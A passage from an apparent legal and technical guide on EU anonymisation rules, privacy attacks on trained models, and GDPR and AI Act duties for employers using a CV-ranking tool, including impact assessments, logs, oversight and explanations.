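The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation incorporate the ruling. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that anonymity now depends not only on the data but also on who holds them and what the holder can realistically do with them. Once final, the guidelines would replace a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026.

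A company first has to decide whose ability to identify people counts. Usually it is the ability of those for whom the data are meant to be anonymous, but a processor takes on the position of its controller. So when the developer of the ranking tool scores new CVs on an employer's instructions, the CVs are personal data for both companies even if the employer removed the names, because the employer knows who the applicants are.

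The company can then choose between two approaches. Under the contextual approach, it examines what data each relevant party could get, what else that party knows, and what it could do with the data. Under the simplified approach, it ignores these differences and asks whether anyone could identify someone. The contextual approach matches the legal test, but the company may overlook a party's capabilities and wrongly conclude that data are anonymous. The simplified approach may instead lead it to treat anonymous data as personal. That approach isn't a separate legal standard, so failing it doesn't definitively prove that the data are personal. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a problem appears.

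Both approaches use the same three criteria. The wording for linkage follows William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026).

| Criterion | The data pass if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values relates to a single individual | Only one CV goes from nursing to forestry |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to data about the same person elsewhere | The CV matches a public career profile |
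| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual | Two salary totals reveal one engineer's pay |

Data that pass all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate whether the failure allows someone to single out a person. Nearly every detailed dataset will fail the first criterion, so much of the practical work will be this investigation.

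Adding noise doesn't reliably prevent linkage, because slightly wrong values can still identify the right person. The EDPB expects data to pass the linkage test if nobody has recorded the same facts elsewhere, as with answers to an opinion poll that contain no demographic details.

A dataset is anonymous only if identification is unlikely for everyone in it. If the developer had a million CVs and could not rule out identifying 200 of the applicants, it would have to treat the whole set as personal data, or remove those 200 CVs and handle them separately.

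### Inference, and a test that resembles differential privacy

Companies build datasets to draw conclusions from them, so if the inference criterion barred all inference, almost no useful dataset would count as anonymous. The EDPB therefore bars only inferences that are both specific and meaningful.

An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. Internal reports show that there are six engineers and that five of them, in one team, earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both the published total and the reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

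To be meaningful, an inference must also be able to affect the person's rights or interests, and must rely on the data rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population. Suppose a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and then refuses a new applicant who has them. The bank's conclusion about the applicant is personal data and may do real harm, but it doesn't make the loan records personal data, because the applicant was never in them. Likewise, a ranking model doesn't contain personal data merely because it predicts something about each new applicant.

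If a company can't trace the reasoning behind a conclusion, the EDPB suggests producing the anonymised data twice, once with a person's records and once without them, to tell whether the conclusion is a general pattern or a fact about that person. A conclusion that follows from both versions comes from the population, but if it follows only from the version with their records, the anonymised data relate to that person.

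Differential privacy is based on the same comparison the EDPB uses, but it covers every person at once. A company that runs the comparison directly has to repeat it for each person who might be at risk.

Revealing that a person is in a dataset can itself harm them. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone works out from supposedly anonymous data that Alex was in the original dataset, which covered members of a rowing club, and so learns that Alex is a member. This hardly matters for a rowing club, but it would matter a lot if the dataset covered patients at an addiction clinic.

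### How far the draft departs from 2014

The 2014 opinion already had three criteria: singling out, linkage and inference. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that singling out is now called record isolation. Failing a criterion did not rule out anonymity in 2014 either, since the opinion called for a thorough evaluation of the risks in that case.

The biggest change is that the same data can now be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. A controller may keep the original records and still produce a version that is anonymous for someone else. Another important change is the limits on inference, which allow research data to support conclusions about people in general. The EDPB also applies the criteria to AI models and synthetic data, from which someone might extract facts about an individual by entering what they already know.

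Companies that assessed their data under the 2014 opinion before the new guidelines came out don't have to redo the assessment. But if a leak or a better technique makes identification likely, the data become personal again, and whoever processes them is accountable from then on. The EDPB recommends periodic checks, which a company can only carry out if it documented how it anonymised the data. Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so it needs a legal ground and, for sensitive data, an exception under Article 9 GDPR.

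### When a trained model counts as anonymous

A trained model is harder to assess than a table because it usually contains parameters, not records that anyone can look up. The EDPB concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that information about people may nevertheless remain "absorbed" in those parameters, and that a model trained on personal data can't automatically count as anonymous.

Some models can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to provide personal data about people in the training data. The EDPB gives the example of a model that imitates one individual's voice after training on recordings of it. For all others, authorities have to decide case by case. The model is anonymous only if, with means reasonably likely to be used, there is an insignificant likelihood of:

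1. extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical methods;
2. obtaining such data from the model's answers to queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

This must hold for every person in the training data. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation that must consider people with direct access to the model as well as ordinary users. A model that anyone can download will usually need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use. An output filter helps with the second condition but does not protect against someone who has the parameters.

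The EDPB lists the evidence that authorities may examine:

- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it left out unsuitable ones;
- whether it filtered, pseudonymised or anonymised the data before training;
- whether it used training methods that reduce memorisation, above all differential privacy;
- whether audits or code reviews confirmed that it built the model as planned;
- how often and how thoroughly it tested the model against known attacks, including membership inference, the reproduction of training data, and the reconstruction of records;
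- the documentation of all this, including any advice from its data protection officer.

None of these items is decisive on its own, and passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the test covered. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has breached the accountability principle. A developer that asserts that its model is anonymous without adequate documentation therefore risks such a finding even if the assertion is true.

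### The Hamburg authority's opposite view

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority reached a different conclusion about language models. In the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), it argued that these models store no personal data. On this view, merely storing one on a server would not count as processing personal data. People could request access, correction or erasure only for the system's inputs and outputs. Unlawful training would not affect the lawfulness of using the model.

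The Hamburg authority first argues that a language model's text fragments and learned probabilities do not point to a particular person. Language models split text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how likely each fragment is to follow others in a given context. The authority contrasts the fragments and probabilities with the identifiers in the Court of Justice's case law, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which serve to single out a person or a person's property.

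Its second argument is that attacks which recover training data don't prove otherwise. These attacks require expertise, and the attacker needs the original training data to tell real extracted text from invented text. A 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues reported a cost of only 200 dollars, but the authority objects that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. On this view, attackers are not reasonably likely to use these means.

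The token argument seems weak, because computers store all text as numbers. The important question is whether someone can get the information back. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. The Hamburg authority replies that no key can restore a model's training data in full, as a key can for an encrypted file. But the GDPR protects each person separately, so a model isn't anonymous if someone can recover even one person's address from it.

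The argument about effort was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the EDPB's 2026 draft treats known techniques as generally affordable. An attacker can also sometimes confirm extracted data without the training data, for example by calling an extracted telephone number. The EDPB noted in the Opinion that some people obtain personal data from a model by accident. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), agrees with the EDPB on the facts, stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

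Hamburg is right that a plausible statement about a real person doesn't prove that a model memorised anything, because a language model can produce a correct birthday by chance. But Hamburg's paper covers only language models, so it would be little help to the developer of the ranking tool if the tool worked by storing past applicants' records and comparing each new applicant with the most similar ones.

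The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on the question. For now, a developer in Hamburg would be unwise to rely on the paper, because the authority described it as a contribution to debate, and national authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's Opinion.

### What tests of real models can show

Two experiments from the section on techniques bear on this disagreement. Google's ordinary Gemma models copied some of their training passages nearly word for word, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models store nothing. When trained with differential privacy, VaultGemma copied none of about a million passages, and the small model that Ramesh and colleagues trained at ε = 13 or below learned none of their invented facts. So some models retain individual texts, but a developer can prevent this by accepting lower accuracy. That fits the EDPB's case-by-case approach better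 than a general rule in either direction.

Even if such a test produces no copies, the model may still have memorized many passages. If a random sample of a million passages produces no copies, the true rate is very likely below about three in a million, but three in a million of VaultGemma's roughly 12.7 billion training sequences would still be some 38,000. Google doesn't have to rely on the test alone, because differential privacy gives a separate guarantee for every sequence. A developer without such a guarantee would have only the test, even though the EDPB's standard covers every person.

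Differential privacy also protects much better against extraction than against membership inference. Suppose an attacker trying to guess a secret number in someone's record starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. At ε = 2, access to the model can raise that chance to at most about 55 in a million (leaving δ aside). The maximum increase is a factor of e^4 because changing the number amounts to removing one record and adding another. But if the attacker only wants to know whether the person's record was in the data, and starts with a 50% chance of being right, the model could raise that to 88% in the worst case. A developer could therefore have good evidence that nobody can extract anyone's details, but be unable to rule out that someone could discover who was in the dataset.

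### Why average success rates mislead

Developers often report the average accuracy of membership inference attacks, such as 52% where guessing would give 50%. Even when the average is this close to chance, a few people can be seriously harmed.

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, half of whom had applications in the ranking tool's training data. Attack A is slightly informative about everybody. It flags 60% of the people who were in the data and 40% of those who weren't, so it is right 60% of the time. Attack B identifies with certainty that 50 people with unusual CVs were in the data and guesses at random for the other 9,950. On average, it gets 5,025 answers right, or 50.25%.

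If an attacker used attack A on a million people, 5,000 of whom were in the data, it would flag about 401,000 people and be right about 3,000 of them, less than 1%. Anyone it flags could therefore easily be a false alarm. Attack B would give the attacker 50 names, even though it looks almost harmless when judged by the average.

The difference shows when the tester allows only a few false alarms. For example, the tester might let the attack wrongly flag at most 0.1% of the people who were not in the data, or five out of 5,000.

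| | Average accuracy | People correctly flagged, with 5 false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| Attack A | 60% | About 8 | 60% |
| Attack B | 50.25% | About 55 | 92% |

The success rate at a low false-positive rate is therefore the more useful figure, because it shows whether an attacker can be confident about anyone. The EDPB's draft also requires this confidence. Under the draft, an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but it fails if the attacker can't tell which guess is correct. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of a whole workforce, gets one right, and doesn't know which.

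Measuring this takes many people. With 1,000 outsiders in the test, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to one person, so the result depends on luck. With 10,000, it corresponds to ten. A developer with too few outsiders should instead test the most unusual records one by one, training the model with and without each. This takes a lot of computing power for a large language model, but a ranking model built on CVs is small enough to retrain many times.

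### One set of hospital records, two holders

Suppose a hospital has records of 40,000 patients whose lungs it scanned. It replaces the names with random codes, keeps the key that links the codes to the names, and gives the records to a company that wants to train a cancer detection model. Each record contains sex, year of birth, postcode area, month of admission, measurements from the scan, and the diagnosis.

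The records are personal data for the hospital because it has the key. It needs a legal ground for preparing and sharing them, and an Article 9 exception because they concern health. Under *EDPS v SRB*, it must also tell patients about the developer when it collects their data. If it collected the records earlier for treatment, the GDPR requires it to notify patients before using them for a new purpose. These duties apply even if the developer can't identify the patients.

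Whether the records are personal data for the developer depends first on its role. If it trains the model on the hospital's behalf, it is a processor, and the records are personal data for it too. If it decides for itself why and how to use the records, the EDPB would assess the developer's own means of identifying patients. The developer would have to show that it can't get the key and that it can't identify patients without it.

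The developer can check the second point by counting. Two sexes, 80 birth years and 100 postcode areas make 16,000 combinations, with an average of 2.5 patients in each. If the patients were spread evenly, about 3,300 of them would be alone in their combination. Adding the month of admission makes 192,000 combinations, and about 32,500 patients, or 81%, would be alone. A colleague who remembers that someone was in hospital in March could find that person's diagnosis. If the hospital drops the month and uses ten-year age bands and ten regions, the number of combinations falls to 160, with an average of 250 patients in each.

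The scan measurements will still make most records unique, so the data will probably fail the first criterion. But the EDPB considers physiological values hard to link to other data when they vary over time and hospitals collect them from many patients. The developer would have to show that nobody who could realistically obtain the records has the same measurements with a name attached.

That includes its own staff, authorities with legal powers, and hackers. In a similar example, the EDPB lets a research institute exclude from its assessment anyone who knows that a particular patient is in the data, such as a close relative, because the institute's security is strong and a leak is very unlikely to reach them. This exclusion would be harder to justify if the records contained genetic data. Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out in *It's all 'relative'* that keeping relatives from receiving a dataset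 doesn't stop others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify a person in it.

| | Hospital | Independent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the coded records | Personal, because it has the key | Anonymous only if it can't identify anyone |
| What it has to show | Legal ground, Article 9 exception, notice to patients | No access to the key; no match with other data; secure storage |
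| Contract that forbids identification | Useful as an extra safeguard | Not enough on its own |
| What could change the answer | Destroying the key and the original records | A leak, new data about the patients, or sharing the records or the model |

The developer has to assess the trained model separately. If it publishes the model, relatives whom it could previously exclude gain access to something derived from the records. A neighbour who knows a patient's age, sex and region could enter them into the model and check whether its prediction is unusually confident. The developer would need to show that this reveals nothing specific about any of the 40,000 patients, including the one 97-year-old in a remote valley.

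The choice of patients also affects what someone can learn from the model. If the hospital sent only records of people with lung cancer, anyone who learned that a patient was in the training data would know the diagnosis. With all 40,000 examined patients in the data, they would learn only that the hospital had examined the patient's lungs. The developer can reduce the harm further by keeping the model on its own servers and returning only a coarse result, but then its claim of anonymity for outsiders depends on nobody stealing the parameters.

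## What must an organisation do when it uses an AI system on people's data?

Every CV that an employer uploads to the tool is personal data, so the GDPR applies from the first upload, even if the trained model is anonymous. The AI Act's duties for deployers of Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, but they may not apply to some employers. Article 111(2) exempts "operators" of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, and the term includes deployers in the consolidated Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces. Like the developer's exemption, the employer's lasts until the system's design changes significantly.

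### Before use: the data protection impact assessment

Article 35 GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. One case it names is an extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them. The tool doesn't have to make the decision alone, so the employer needs an assessment even if a recruiter picks the interviewees. The assessment has four parts:

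1. A description of the processing. The employer traces a CV from its careers page to the developer's servers, the recruiter's screen and finally deletion.
2. Necessity and proportionality. With 30 applicants, a recruiter could read every CV in an afternoon, so the tool would be hard to justify. With 2,000 it is easier.
3. The risks to applicants, such as an unfair rejection or a leak.
4. The measures against those risks.

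If a high risk remains despite the measures, Article 36 GDPR requires the employer to consult its data protection authority before processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give advice, and can take six more in complex cases.

The employer can't do the third part alone, because it didn't build the tool. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the developer must supply instructions that state the tool's tested accuracy, what could reduce it, foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well the tool performs for particular groups. Article 26(9) requires the employer to use this information in its assessment.

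The figures for each group matter most. In the developer's earlier experiment, the tool agreed with recruiters on 70% of applications with foreign qualifications and on about 78.6% of the rest. An employer with foreign qualifications in half its applications should expect about 74% agreement overall, and should plan its checks around those applications, where agreement was lower.

Until December 2027, the employer can rely on Article 28 GDPR if the developer scores the CVs on its own servers, because that article obliges a processor to help its controller with the assessment. If the employer installs the software itself, the developer isn't its processor, and the employer has to get the information it needs for the assessment through the purchase contract.

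### Who also needs a fundamental rights impact assessment?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a second assessment from three groups of deployers:

- bodies governed by public law;
- private entities that provide public services;
- organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Organisations in the first two groups must assess every Annex III system they use, except those for critical infrastructure. The third group must assess only the credit or insurance system.

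If our employer is a logistics company, it doesn't need to do this assessment, but a city using the same tool does. A bank must assess its credit-scoring system but not its hiring tool. The case of a private hospital is less clear. Recital 96 lists healthcare as an example of a public service, along with education, social services, housing and the administration of justice. Hiring nurses isn't itself a public service, but under the wording of Article 27 the duty depends on the kind of organisation, not on what it uses the system for, so the hospital should probably assess the tool.

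The assessment must cover six elements. A city that has already done its data protection impact assessment will have material for most of them.

| Element in Article 27(1) | What the city probably has already | What it may have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Process in which it uses the system | The path of a CV from upload to deletion | Where the ranking fits into the hiring procedure |
| Period and frequency of use | Retention periods | 80 vacancies a year for three years |
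| People and groups affected | Applicants in general | Groups at particular risk, such as people returning from parental leave |
| Specific risks of harm | Leaks and unfair rankings | Effects on other rights, such as equal access to public jobs |
| Human oversight | A way to have a person reconsider a result | Who oversees the tool, following the developer's instructions |
| Response if harm occurs | A plan for data breaches | A complaints procedure, and someone with the power to stop the tool |

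The city must assess its first use of the system and does not need a new assessment for each vacancy. In similar cases, it may rely on earlier assessments, including one by the provider, but it must update anything that has changed.

Since July 2026, Article 27(4) has let the city refer to the relevant sections of its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, wherever that assessment already meets an Article 27 obligation. The 2024 text provided only that the fundamental rights assessment should complement the data protection assessment. The EU's amending regulation also contains a new Article 27(5), which requires the AI Office's questionnaire template to leave room for such references.

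EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) welcomes the survival of the second assessment but warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows it to data protection risks. *AI Omnibus*, a comment by the civil-society legal organisation ECNL, accepts the change, which ECNL had recommended, although it considers data protection assessments incomplete on fundamental rights in practice. The wording supports ECNL's calmer view, since the city can refer only to obligations it has met. Article 35 GDPR also covers risks to all rights and freedoms, so a good first assessment will already discuss discrimination. EDRi's concern applies to cities that rely on a poor first assessment.

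Copying material from the data protection impact assessment into the template is safer than referring to it. The city must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template, but it normally keeps the data protection impact assessment to itself, so references would point to a document the authority doesn't have.

### Input data and logs

Article 26(4) requires the employer to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Representativeness makes little sense for a single CV, but it matters for the applications the employer uploads over time, for instance if it includes those from its own website but leaves out those that arrive on paper. Because the data must also be relevant, an employer using a tool designed to read CVs shouldn't add medical certificates or references that happened to be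 in the same folder.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, so that companies can trace risks and monitor how it works. Article 12(3) sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A log for the ranking tool can therefore leave out the CV. It could record the time, the vacancy, a code for the applicant, the model version, the score and whether the recruiter departed from the ranking. Without the CV, though, nobody can repeat the scoring to find out why an applicant got a particular score. The employer could keep the CVs separately and delete them on a separate schedule.

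Both the provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. This minimum applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The exception probably covers specific laws that set a shorter period. It probably does not allow earlier deletion whenever the GDPR's storage limitation principle suggests it, because the GDPR contains no fixed periods and a legal duty to keep a log for six months is itself a reason why keeping it is necessary.

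The Act sets no maximum retention period for logs, so the limit comes from the GDPR. The usual reason for keeping a log past six months is to defend against a discrimination claim. In Germany, a rejected applicant generally has two months to claim compensation and then three months to sue, so six months is enough. France allows five years, which gives an employer there an argument for keeping the log longer, but that argument is weaker for the full CVs of thousands of people who will never complain.

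If the developer runs the tool, the logs are on its servers. A processor normally has to delete or return all data when the contract ends, unless EU law requires it to store them. Article 19 does require this, so from December 2027 the developer must keep an employer's logs until they are six months old, even if the contract has ended. This duty does not give it the right to train on them.

### Telling applicants and workers

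Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The GDPR already requires the employer to give applicants a privacy notice when it collects their data, which must include who will receive the data and how long the employer will keep it. One paragraph in the application form can meet both requirements.

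Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Outside applicants aren't workers yet, so this mainly matters when the tool also ranks staff for promotion. It arguably covers the recruiters too, because the log records how often each of them overruled the tool. Article 2(11) allows national law to give workers more protection, and in some countries the works council will be involved in the decision.

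### Human oversight

The developer must design the tool so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)). These people must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

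If 200 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top ten CVs, the recruiter oversees the choice among those ten, but the software alone has rejected the other 190. Reading all 200 would defeat the purpose of the tool. A compromise is to also read 20 random CVs from the lower 190. If 5% of those 190 people deserved an interview, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). Over five such vacancies the chance is above 99%, so the employer would soon notice a problem, although too late for some of the applicants.

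The employer must also monitor the tool and report what it finds (Article 26(5)). Under the Act, a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the employer discovers that the tool has unlawfully discriminated, it must therefore immediately inform the developer first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The employer may use sensitive data to test for discrimination under the conditions of Article 4a.

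### When does a ranking count as a decision?

Article 22 GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Unless the law provides its own safeguards, the person can still demand that a human steps in, give their view and contest the decision.

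In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice considered whether a company that calculates a score can itself be making an automated decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring court, banks did so in almost all cases of a low score. Otherwise the applicant would lack legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

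The ranking tool scores candidates on the employer's behalf, so the employer is responsible for the score under Article 22. A platform that scored candidates for its own purposes and sold the scores to many employers would be closer to SCHUFA. It doesn't help the employer much that the tool only ranks people. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that even an online platform's selection of content for its users may be a "decision" if it can have serious consequences.

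So the employer needs to know how much its recruiters rely on the ranking. Frequent agreement with the ranking is weak evidence of reliance, because the tool may simply be good. A better check is to have recruiters shortlist ten people for some vacancies without seeing the ranking. If they pick six of the tool's top ten without it and nearly all ten with it, the ranking accounts for most of the increase. Such an employer probably falls under Article 22, and the exceptions are unlikely to help. Applicants can hardly refuse consent freely, and automated rejection is rarely necessary for a contract when a recruiter could read more of the applications.

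### What explanation can a rejected applicant get?

Any applicant can use Article 15 GDPR to obtain a copy of their data, including the CV, score and rank. For decisions under Article 22, the employer must also give meaningful information about the logic involved.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the company responsible for the check must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. One suitable method is to show how far different data would have changed the result.

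Suppose an applicant scored 61 and the lowest score on the ten-person shortlist was 68. The employer could write that a forklift licence would have raised the applicant's score to 70, while removing a 14-month career gap would have raised it only to 63. The applicant would learn what counted without seeing anyone else's CV. The employer needs the developer's help to calculate such figures, so it should check before buying that the tool can produce them.

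Under the ruling, if the developer objects that its scoring method is a trade secret, the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

These judgments don't cover applicants whose recruiter actually made the decision and used the ranking as one input. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for this case. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from an Annex III system, if they significantly affect a person in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so the GDPR still governs explanations of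 fully automated rejections.

A piece on the website of the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, because it is overshadowed by the GDPR's and covers only high-risk systems. That seems too pessimistic for hiring, where a person nearly always has some part in the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The forklift example would meet that standard, but "we used AI as a support tool" would not.

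Article 86 may not be usable yet. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. On paper that date stands, because the 2026 amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. An employer could reply, first, that the rules classifying a hiring tool as high-risk are in the postponed part. Second, Article 111(2), read literally, exempts operators of existing high-risk systems, including every hiring tool in use today, from the whole Act until a significant change after December 2027. However, leaving Article 86 out of the postponement would be pointless if nobody could rely on it before 2027. The employer's second reply seems the stronger argument, so for now a rejected applicant should base a request on the GDPR and mention Article 86 only in addition.

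### How a deployer becomes a provider

An employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants (Article 25). After a rebranding, a contract can leave the provider's duties with the developer. A modification is substantial if the first conformity assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

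Changing the number of interview slots is harmless. Training the tool further on the employer's own hiring records ("fine-tuning") can change its accuracy and bias. If the developer planned for customers to do this, tested it and described it in the instructions, the employer remains a deployer. Otherwise, the employer probably becomes the provider of the new version. It then needs its own technical documentation, conformity assessment and CE marking, and the developer must help by providing information and access. The developer can't avoid this duty by declaring that its system must not be made high-risk, because the ranking tool is already high-risk.

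### Fine-tuning and prompts under the GDPR

Fine-tuning also gives the employer new duties under the GDPR, whether or not it becomes a provider. Training a model on old applications is a new purpose, so the employer needs a legal ground, must pass the same compatibility test as the client firms, and must revise its data protection impact assessment. Unless the new model is anonymous, requests for access and erasure can extend to it, and a model trained on a few thousand applications from one firm is likely to retain unusual ones.

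If the developer fine-tunes the model on the employer's instructions, it remains a processor as long as it keeps the result for that employer alone. If it uses the result for itself or for others, the employer must also justify disclosing the CVs to another controller.

Many employers will send CVs to an outside language model, for example to summarise them, rather than fine-tune one. Each prompt containing a CV discloses personal data to the model's supplier. The supplier is a processor if a contract under Article 28 GDPR limits it to the employer's instructions. If its terms let it train on prompts, it is a controller for that training, and the employer has disclosed the CVs for the supplier's own purposes. A recruiter who pastes a CV into a private chatbot account usually permits such training without noticing. If the supplier processes the data outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international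 transfers also apply.

Removing the names first is good practice, but the prompt is still personal data because the employer knows who the applicants are. AI agents make prompts harder to control because an agent with access to a recruiter's mailbox may send whole conversations to the model when the recruiter asked for only one summary. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that the regulator recently engaged with several global technology companies over such tools and related model training.

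### The duties and their dates

The December 2027 dates apply only to systems that aren't covered by the exemption for systems already on the market. For tools meant for public authorities, that exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

| Duty | Source | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a data protection impact assessment | Articles 35 and 36 GDPR | May 2018 |
| Use the provider's information in it | Articles 13 and 26(9) AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
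| Carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (certain deployers) | Article 27 AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Have a contract with each processor | Article 28 GDPR | May 2018 |
| Support the AI literacy of staff | Article 4 AI Act | February 2025; reworded July 2026 |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data | Article 26(4) AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Articles 14 and 26(2) AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
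| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Article 26(5) AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Articles 19 and 26(6) AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Delete personal data, including logs, once they are no longer necessary | Article 5(1)(e) GDPR | May 2018 |
| Give applicants a privacy notice | Articles 13 and 14 GDPR | May 2018 |
| Tell applicants about the high-risk system | Article 26(11) AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
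| Inform workers and their representatives | Article 26(7) AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Avoid solely automated decisions unless an exception applies | Article 22 GDPR | May 2018 |
| Give access to data and, for automated decisions, to the logic | Article 15 GDPR | May 2018 |
| Explain decisions based on a high-risk system's output | Article 86 AI Act | 2 August 2026 on paper; doubtful before December 2027 |
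| Take on the provider's duties after rebranding or substantial modification | Articles 16 and 25 AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

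## How much privacy protection is enough, and who decides?

Many of the duties in the previous sections depend on a judgment of degree. The developer of the ranking tool must provide "appropriate" security for the job applications. The developer may use sensitive data to test for bias only as far as "strictly necessary", and only with "state-of-the-art" protection. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets numbers for these terms, such as a maximum ε or a minimum group size in a dataset. The developer first decides how much protection is enough, and an authority or a court may later find that decision wrong.

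### What the legal standards compare

Under Articles 25 and 32 GDPR, the measures required depend on both risk and cost, so the same technique can be necessary for one company and excessive for another. Suppose training the ranking tool with differential privacy costs an extra €15,000 in computing. With a million applications in the training data, that is 1.5 cents per application, and the developer would struggle to call it disproportionate. With 2,000 applications, it is €7.50 each, and the model would lose much more accuracy because the same level of protection requires more noise relative to the data. That developer could reasonably keep the model on its own server and return only coarse scores instead.

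In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on the burden of proof in a case about the Bulgarian tax agency (C-340/21), after hackers had published data on millions of people. The Court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was appropriate. National courts must assess the actual measures against the actual risks, so a company can be in breach even if it has never had a leak.

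Whether a company's measures are "state of the art" depends on what is available elsewhere. Under the EDPB's guidelines on Article 25, the standard changes over time, so controllers must keep up with the technology on the market. German lawyers place state of the art on a three-step scale, above generally accepted practice and below the latest scientific findings. On that scale, pseudonymisation is generally accepted practice, secure aggregation and enclaves are probably state of the art, and running a large language model entirely under homomorphic encryption is still research.

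A privacy measure can become outdated as attacks improve. Federated learning on its own looked like strong protection until researchers began to reconstruct training records from the model updates. A developer that sends unprotected updates today would find it hard to call that state of the art. Article 25 of the GDPR applies during processing as well as planning, so the developer has to keep comparing its measures with the state of the art.

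Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, while Article 4a, on sensitive data, requires "state-of-the-art" measures without that qualification. This may mean that sensitive data need newer techniques than most of the industry has adopted, but the difference could also be an accident of drafting.

Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation comes closest to defining adequate protection. It treats safeguards against AI-generated intimate images as adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood in the specific case. The recital doesn't apply to leaks of personal data, but its test would also suit them, because a developer that adopted a popular technique without checking whether it worked would fail the second requirement.

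Whether the use of sensitive data is "strictly necessary" depends on the alternatives, so the standard can become harder to meet even if the risk stays the same. If synthetic data improve enough by 2029 to reveal biases that testers can now detect only with real data on ethnic origin, Article 4a will no longer permit a test that it permits today.

| Standard | Question for the company | Does cost count? | What changes the answer |
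|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate (Articles 25 and 32 GDPR) | Do the measures fit the risk? | Yes | New attacks, cheaper techniques, more data |
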